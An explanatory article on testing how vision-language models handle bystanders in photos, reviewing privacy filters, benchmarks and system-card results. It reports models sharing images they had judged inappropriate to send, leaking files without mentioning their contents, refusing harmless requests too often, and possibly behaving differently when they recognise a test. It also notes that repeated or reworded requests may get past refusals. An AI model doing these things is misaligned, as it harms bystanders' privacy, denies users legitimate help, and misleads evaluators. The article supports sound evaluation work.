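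### Missed people and scanned faces

A filter can only hide the people it finds. In its main test, the system by Umair and colleagues found 97.6% of people, missing about one in 40. An average like this could conceal a much worse result for a minority. For example, a detector would score 97.6% overall if it found 99% of people in a group making up nine tenths of the population, but only 85% of everyone else. Developers should therefore report misses separately by skin tone, age and type of dress.

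Filters can also miss small faces. BLINDSPOT's detector needs a face to be about 20 pixels across. If a filter shrinks a 4,000-pixel-wide photo to 1,280 pixels to search it quickly, then uploads the full-size version, a face 19 pixels wide in the small copy could escape detection and reach the provider 59 pixels wide.

The filter also has to examine every face, including those of people who would object. Finding a face doesn't require identifying the person, and neither QGVM nor BLINDSPOT needs to identify anyone. The system by Umair and colleagues computes a face template for each person it tracks, so that it can restore the image of someone who later consents. It encrypts the templates, but a bystander may not want a stranger's glasses to make one at all. For a photo of a menu, nobody needs the original faces back, so the filter can do without templates.

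### Which café questions survive?

Suppose the menu and the friend's pills are on the table, and the waiter, the child and the street sign are behind it. The table below assumes each filter works perfectly.

| Question | Background blurred | All faces blurred | Only what the question needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the menu say? | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable |
| Who is the waiter? | Not answerable | First name, from the badge | First name, from the badge |
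| Where does the child go to school? | Not answerable | Perhaps, from the crest and sign | Perhaps, from the crest and sign |
| Does the friend look ill? | The assistant can guess from her face and pills | It can still guess from the pills | It can guess from her face |

Blurring the background works well here because the harmless question is about the table and two of the intrusive ones are about people behind it. It also prevents the assistant from answering later questions about the child in the same conversation. But the user still has the original and can upload it again with the filter off.

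Blurring the background does not protect the friend. For the menu question, the third filter would hide her and everyone else, so it is the best of the three for translation. Blurring faces is the weakest because the badge, the crest and the pills remain legible.

If the menu is on a blackboard behind the counter, however, blurring the background removes the answer. The third filter can black out the waiter in front of the board and keep the board visible, which works unless he is covering the prices. A blind user might instead ask whether the waiter is coming over, or whether anyone at the next table is waving. A filter that hid the people in the background would remove the information the user needs.

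## How can a model's treatment of bystanders be tested?

If a user shares a photo that shows a menu and a waiter, a filter on the user's phone can hide the waiter when the question is about the menu, but the model has to decide what to say when the question is about the waiter. Counting refusals is a poor test of that decision, because some refusals are mistakes and a model may not reveal private information only because it doesn't have it. Tests can measure four things.

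| What a test measures | A question about the café photo that tests it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can identify someone or infer a fact about them | Which of these five names is the waiter's? |
| Whether it notices a privacy risk | Does this photo contain private information? |
| Whether it withholds what it should | What is the waiter's full name? |
| Whether it still helps with harmless requests | What does the menu say? |

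Recognising people, withholding information about them and remaining useful are separate abilities, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. GPT-5 refused many of the questions that Sun and colleagues asked about invented people, although it could probably have answered most of them. A weaker model might reveal just as little because it recognises nobody, but that protection would disappear when the provider upgraded it. A model that refuses every question about a photo reveals nothing about bystanders, but it also can't help the user with the photo.

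*Multi-PA* (2024) has one group of tests for whether models recognise private images, private questions and inappropriate flows of information, and another for what information they disclose.

### Noticing a risk without acting on it

A model's judgment about whether to share a photo can differ greatly from what it does, as results from *MPCI-Bench* show. The benchmark has 1,026 pairs of scenarios like the one with the festival photo. Both scenarios in a pair use the same image, but sharing it is appropriate in only one. The researchers placed models in a simulated workspace with email, messaging and stored pictures, and stopped each task just before the step that would send something. They asked the model whether sharing would be appropriate and, separately, told it to finish the task.

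GPT-5 classified 89.7% of these cases correctly, and its published scores imply that it identified about 84% of the inappropriate ones. But when it had to finish the task, it shared the image in 56.9% of the inappropriate cases. So in at least four out of ten inappropriate cases, it shared an image that it had separately classified as inappropriate to share. Qwen3-VL-30B identified about 85% of the inappropriate cases and shared the image in 91.6% of them.

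On average, in 59% of the image leaks, the model attached the file without describing what it showed. A tester who read only the model's text would have missed these leaks.

The scenarios are harsh because the researchers made the image necessary to the task, so a model could protect the person only by leaving the task unfinished. They also involve sending a picture to someone else, which differs from answering a question about it. Still, watching what a model does is clearly a better test than asking whether it would respect a bystander's privacy.

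### OpenAI's identification test

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and how the company tested them, includes an early test of whether a model withholds people's identities. OpenAI asked the model to name people in photos of public figures and of its own employees. After training, the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

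OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that guessed would have scored about 20%. A score of 0% therefore reflects refusals and doesn't show that the model couldn't recognise anyone. OpenAI measured that ability separately, by checking whether the model could match a person to a reference photo and name prominent people from a single picture.

The employee photos are weaker evidence of restraint, because Sam Altman was apparently the only person at the company whom the model could recognise. When the model refused to name an engineer whose face it had never learned, it followed the rule but had no name to withhold.

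A model that refuses 98% of the time may still answer a user who keeps asking. If each attempt is independent, a user who asks ten times has an 18% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and rewording the question may work much better than repeating it.

The model also refused to say whether two photos showed the same person, to state traits such as age or race, and to make "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that neither the image nor the text supports, such as someone's personality type. In OpenAI's internal test, the model refused all requests for ungrounded inferences, but only half the refusals used the concise style OpenAI wanted.

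OpenAI did not publish the number of images in the identification test, or how often the model refused harmless questions about people. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day through Be My Eyes, so a needless refusal rate of only 1% would have meant 250 refusals a day. OpenAI recorded the testers' complaints about missing descriptions of faces and called its own refusals "fairly broad but imperfect", but it gave no figure showing whether the problem was shrinking.

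#### Later system cards

OpenAI has since published scores for both kinds of error, at least for text, in its *o1 System Card* (2024). The "not_unsafe" score is the share of answers that kept to the company's policy, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model answered. On the standard test, GPT-4o scored 0.99 on the first measure and 0.91 on the second, while o1 scored 1 and 0.93. Both models were therefore much more likely to refuse a harmless request than to answer a forbidden one. Some of the harmless requests came from XSTest, a collection of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

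OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* uses the same two scores for the standard test, which recent models had nearly mastered. For a harder set of requests, it describes only the score for unsafe answers. The harder set should also be scored for excessive refusals, because a cautious model is most likely to refuse too much when requests are difficult.

Companies also use system cards to cover new risks. The *GPT-4o System Card*, written when OpenAI added audio, lists identifying speakers by voice among the risks OpenAI evaluated, which is the same problem as naming the waiter from his face. OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, opens with the model's ability to find security flaws, a reasonable priority for such a capable model. OpenAI could also apply its two text scores to questions about people in photos without inventing new measures. If other companies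 published the same two scores, outsiders could compare them.

### Can models tell that a photo is private?

Many academic benchmarks test only whether a model detects a risk. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues tested five small open models: Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-VL, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.6. They used three existing photo collections, the largest being VISPR, which has about 8,000 test images. The models had to classify whether each photo posed a privacy risk and, in a harder task, identify which categories of private information it contained.

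The researchers scored the harder task with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Llama 3.2, had an average F1 score of 27 out of 100 across the categories on VISPR, and InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored below 10.

One VISPR category, with 565 photos, was "background individuals", meaning people whom the photographer captured unintentionally. Llama 3.2 found 92% of these photos, but its precision was only 10%, so it put roughly 5,200 of the 8,000 photos in this category. It apparently detected people without distinguishing bystanders from subjects. It also found only 2% of the photos that contained biometric data such as faces. Hasan and colleagues showed that specialised software is much better at separating subjects from passers-by.

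Small changes in the instructions had large effects. When the researchers added their list of categories to the simpler task, Llama 3.2's score on VISPR rose from 61.5 to 78.5, while DeepSeek-VL's fell from 75.7 to 39.4. InstructBLIP went from labeling nearly every photo safe to labeling nearly every photo private. Two benchmarks that each use only one wording could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders.

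Tsaprazlis and colleagues chose these models, which have 7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because they could run on phones and similar devices. The models' scores are a poor guide to the large models behind today's assistants, but they are relevant to whether a phone could screen photos by itself.

#### Scoring answers that are neither yes nor no

In *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) asked three open models whether photos were likely to contain private information. "Zero-shot" means that the models had not been trained for this task. The two test sets held 1,796 and 6,912 photos, which people had labelled private or public.

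On the smaller set, LLaVA correctly flagged 89% of the private photos but wrongly flagged 43% of the public ones, for an average success rate of 73% across the two kinds. By the same measure, S2P, a specialised classifier, scored 75%, and the best specialised system scored 83%. LLaVA has 13 billion parameters and took about half a second per image, while S2P has about 24 million and took less than a hundredth of a second. The general models, however, coped well with compression, poor lighting and noise.

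MiniCPM gave no clear answer for 88% of the photos in the smaller set. If the researchers counted an unclear answer as "private", the model appeared to catch 82% of the private photos. If they counted it as "public", it caught 5%. A test of bystander privacy will have the same problem, because assistants often give hedged or partial answers. Testers need to decide how to score these answers before they see the results.

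#### Private for whom?

The labels in these collections don't necessarily reflect what a bystander would want. For the smaller set that Baia and colleagues used, labellers had to imagine that they had taken the photos and knew the people in them. They labelled a photo private if they would show it only to people they trusted. By this standard, a holiday photo with an embarrassed stranger in the background could count as public.

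Children are another gap. VISPR had no label for images of children, so Tsaprazlis and colleagues couldn't test whether the models noticed them there.

*Specify Privacy Yourself* (2025) focuses more explicitly on the user's preferences. According to *MPCI-Bench*, it has about 32,700 cases that pair an image with a question, and the user tells the model what to keep private. This is a useful test for someone who wants to protect their own bank statement. But a waiter in the user's photo can't give the model instructions, so a model could do very well on the benchmark and still tell the user everything about him.

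Newer work on classifiers has improved the detection of private information in photos, but it hasn't tested what a model does after detecting it. *PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches parts of a picture with concepts linked to each type of private information, then uses those matches to choose its labels. It outperformed the competing systems tested on VISPR and one other collection. Its labels could be used to warn users before they upload a photo, but they don't determine which questions an assistant should answer.

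### Staying helpful when the risk is implicit

A picture and a question can each be harmless alone but risky together. A photo of a child in uniform is ordinary, and so is asking when a certain kind of school finishes for the day. Researchers call this an implicit risk, and training a model to avoid it can easily make the model refuse too often.

Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, had a separate AI model grade each answer for safety, from −3 to 3, and helpfulness, from 0 to 3. The grading model was not told which system had written the answer. An answer counted as a success only if it scored 3 for safety and at least 2 for helpfulness.

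In the first test, a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, received existing notes about what each user might intend. Its average safety score rose from 1.63 to 1.77, but it opened with a refusal 45.0% of the time, up from 12.9%, and its share of successful answers fell from 25.0% to 11.7%. Many of the notes contained speculation about bad motives that neither the picture nor the request supported.

Deng and colleagues then wrote new notes that recorded the visible evidence, what remained uncertain, and possible innocent explanations. With these, the success rate rose to 41.7%. To get a similar benefit without notes, they trained a copy of the model on 1,447 examples. The copy wrote an answer after seeing only the picture and the request. The original model, which also saw the note, predicted each next word of that answer, and training moved the copy's predictions towards the original's.

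| Test | Untrained model | Earlier safety training (VLGuard) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit risks (SIUO and HoliSafe) | 43.9% | 40.8% | 53.5% |
| Harmless requests that may look unsafe (MOSSBench) | 29.3% | 8.0% | 37.0% |

The earlier training, VLGuard, made the model lose most of its useful answers on MOSSBench. The new method did better than no training, but the model still failed on almost two thirds of the MOSSBench requests.

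These benchmarks cover many kinds of risk, and Deng and colleagues did not report separate results for bystanders, but the finding about the notes probably applies to bystanders too. A developer who trains a model to treat anyone asking about a face as a suspected stalker should expect it to also refuse the man with the family album.

### Designing a better test

A model shouldn't be able to pass a fair test by deciding whether to answer based only on whether a face is visible. Testers can prevent this by asking several questions about each photo, half of which the model should answer.

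| Requests to answer | Requests to withhold |
|---|---|
| Translate the menu | What is the waiter's full name? |
| Read the waiter's badge aloud | Which school does the child go to? |
| Describe the people at my table | What illness does my friend have? |
| Is anyone waving at me? | Does the waiter look like an illegal immigrant? |

A test with 50 photos and eight requests for each, half of them harmful and half harmless, would have 200 requests of each kind. Without the harmless requests, a model could score 100% by objecting to everything, as it could in the study by Hussain and colleagues.

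Tests should include both requests that name a trait directly and requests that leave the model to bring it up. Direct questions alone would miss a model that refuses to say how old a waiter is but mentions his age when asked to describe the scene. *PrivMark* (2026) introduces BioleakBench, which combines both kinds of request and contains 400 photos of people and 1,600 queries about five attributes.

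Testers should also keep the photo and question the same while changing the context. The right answer may depend on who will receive the picture, as with the festival photo, but other contexts should not change it. For example, a user who claims to have found the waiter's wallet should get the same answer as one who gives no reason.

#### Public and private people

Testing whether a model withholds names requires photos of people it can recognise, such as actors, politicians and a few people who are only slightly famous. Photos of private people test for other failures. For example, the model might give a waiter the name of an actor who looks like him, or identify him by combining his name badge with the café's sign.

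Whether the model should name a politician in a photo depends on the provider's rule, so testers can score the same answers under several rules instead of choosing one for every provider.

#### Several turns and search tools

A user who can't get the name of the school attended by a child in a photo might ask about the crest, then the street sign, then which schools are nearby. Each answer could pass on its own even if the whole conversation identifies the school, so testers should score what the user has learned by the end. They should also start some conversations with a suspicious question and finish with a harmless one, to see whether the model keeps refusing when it no longer needs to.

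Long conversations are already difficult for models. *MMPB* (Kim et al., 2025) tested how well vision-language models adapt to individual users. Most struggled, particularly with staying consistent over a dialogue, and refusals were among the problems.

Testers should run each request once with search tools and once without. If the model withholds a waiter's surname without search but finds it on the café's website with search, the provider has restricted only what the model recalls. Testers should also record the searches, since a query can disclose facts about the waiter even if the model then refuses to answer. They can avoid looking up real people by using an imitation search engine with invented web pages.

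#### Different groups of people

Both error rates may vary with the skin tone, age and gender of the people in the photo. A model might more often refuse to describe dark-skinned people, or be quicker to guess that they are immigrants. An overall average could hide both problems, and comparing only refusals could miss the second.

Photos of different people also differ in clothing, lighting and setting. To isolate the effect of skin tone, testers can generate several versions of one restaurant scene that differ only in the waiter's apparent skin tone, then ask the same questions about each. They need about 430 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. With 200 requests per group, they could reliably detect only large differences.

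### Whose photos should testers use?

Testing how models treat bystanders can itself invade the privacy of the people in the test photos. BioleakBench takes its photos from existing research collections, and many of the people in such collections probably don't know they are included. Labelling their pictures with sensitive traits and publishing the result exposes them further. Testing a commercial assistant also means uploading every photo to its provider. Baia and colleagues avoided this by using models that could run on their own computers, partly to protect the images.

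Using volunteers to act out scenes in a real café can solve much of the consent problem, because they can agree to the specific test, including the upload, and withdraw from later versions of it. But they will be more aware of the camera than real passers-by, and a few dozen volunteers from one university won't resemble the public. Children would need a parent's permission and perhaps shouldn't take part at all.

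Researchers can test models on images of computer-generated people without asking anyone's permission. Sun and colleagues invented all the people in their test, so they could evaluate more than 50 models without exposing anyone. Generated faces also suit comparisons between groups. However, they can't be used to test whether a model recognises a real person, and a generated crowd may lack the blurred, half-hidden faces that make ordinary photos difficult. A model might also detect that a picture is artificial and behave differently.

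The best test would probably use official portraits of politicians to test recognition, photos of consenting adults for everyday scenes, and generated images of people where the test involves children or compares groups. Testers should keep some of the photos secret, because a developer who has the whole test can train a model to pass it.

### When human judges disagree

Someone has to decide which side each request belongs on. For *MPCI-Bench*, GPT-4o wrote and checked the scenarios, and five computer science graduate students then rated a sample of 50. The students' majority view on whether a scenario fitted its label matched GPT-4o's decision in 92% of cases. The students agreed with each other fairly strongly on this question (0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether the stories were realistic (0.10).

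Five students from one field can't represent everybody who might appear in a photo. Work by Niu, Zhang and colleagues on predicting individual preferences shows how much people vary. Even with information about each person's earlier choices, their system got fewer than 12 of 16 scenarios right for about one person in eight. A single label for each photo will therefore be wrong for some of the people it is supposed to protect.

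Testers could recruit two panels of judges, one to imagine being the user and one to imagine being the person in the picture. A request would count toward the main score only if most people on both panels agreed on how the model should respond. "What does the menu say?" and "Where does this child go to school?" would probably qualify. A question about whether a friend looks tired might not. For requests like that, the testers could publish the share of judges who would have answered as the model did. The user panel should include blind people, because sighted judges may underestimate how much blind users lose when a model refuses.

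Disagreement between judges also limits how precisely a test can rank models. If two careful judges agree only 90% of the time, a difference of one percentage point between two models is weak evidence that one treats bystanders better.

### Scoring 400 requests

Suppose the judges have agreed that a model should answer 200 requests and withhold answers to 200 others. The simplest fair score is the average of the model's success rates on the two groups.

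| Model | Answered when it should | Withheld when it should | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses whenever a face appears | 0 of 200 (0%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 50% |
| Answers everything | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 200 (0%) | 50% |
| Uses some judgment | 180 of 200 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 92.5% |
| Is more cautious | 170 of 200 (85%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 92.5% |

A model can't get a high average by refusing every request or by answering every request. It could get high plain accuracy that way if the test were lopsided. If 40 requests should be answered and 360 should be refused, a model that always refuses would be right 90% of the time.

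*MPCI-Bench* tested Mistral Large 3 with several extra instructions meant to stop it from sharing images inappropriately.

| Extra instruction | Shared when it should | Withheld when it should | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 17.9% | 57.6% |
| Reason step by step before sharing | 13.4% | 91.4% | 52.4% |
| Go through a checklist about the image | 90.4% | 37.1% | 63.8% |
| Check whether sharing fits privacy norms | 92.0% | 70.4% | 81.2% |

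Step-by-step reasoning reduced leaks the most, from 82.1% to 8.6%, but the model's average score was hardly better than that of one that always refuses. Asking the model to check the flow of information against privacy norms worked far better overall, though it still leaked on three images in ten. The same instruction worked even better for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose leaks fell from 80.0% to 13.1% while appropriate sharing fell only from 92.5% to 90.4%.

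An average score doesn't show which errors are worse. The last two models in the 400-request example both score 92.5%, but they would behave differently in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 should be refused. Out of 100,000 requests, the model that uses some judgment would needlessly refuse 9,990 and wrongly answer about 5. The more cautious model would needlessly refuse 14,985 and, if its test result held up, wrongly answer none. Whether 5 wrong answers are worse than about 5,000 extra refusals depends on what the answers reveal. Revealing an abused woman's address is far worse than guessing somebody's age, so testers should publish both error rates and describe the failures.

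Some requests also need a partial answer. When a blind user asks for a description of the lunch, a good reply mentions the friend and her smile but leaves out the label on her pills. The grader has to check both what the reply includes and what it leaves out. Deng and colleagues similarly required a single answer to be both safe and helpful.

### What 200 trials without a failure can show

The more cautious model withheld everything it should have, but a run without failures doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 200 is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

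(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%. When no trials fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate of 1.5%, a million such requests would produce 15,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The other model failed on 10 of the 200 requests where it should have withheld information, but its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%.

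The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble what users will ask. Four questions about each of 50 photos give less information than 200 unrelated requests, because a model that misreads one photo may fail on all four. If the 200 requests are divided equally among four groups of people, the limit for each group is about 5.8%. A determined user will also search for a wording that works, including wordings the test's designers didn't think of.

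OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in tests of whether the model behaves as intended doesn't establish that it is reliable across settings. OpenAI says readers should also consider the signs that the model can tell when someone is testing it. A model that recognises a staged café photo as a test might protect the waiter in it more carefully than it would protect a waiter in a user's real photo.
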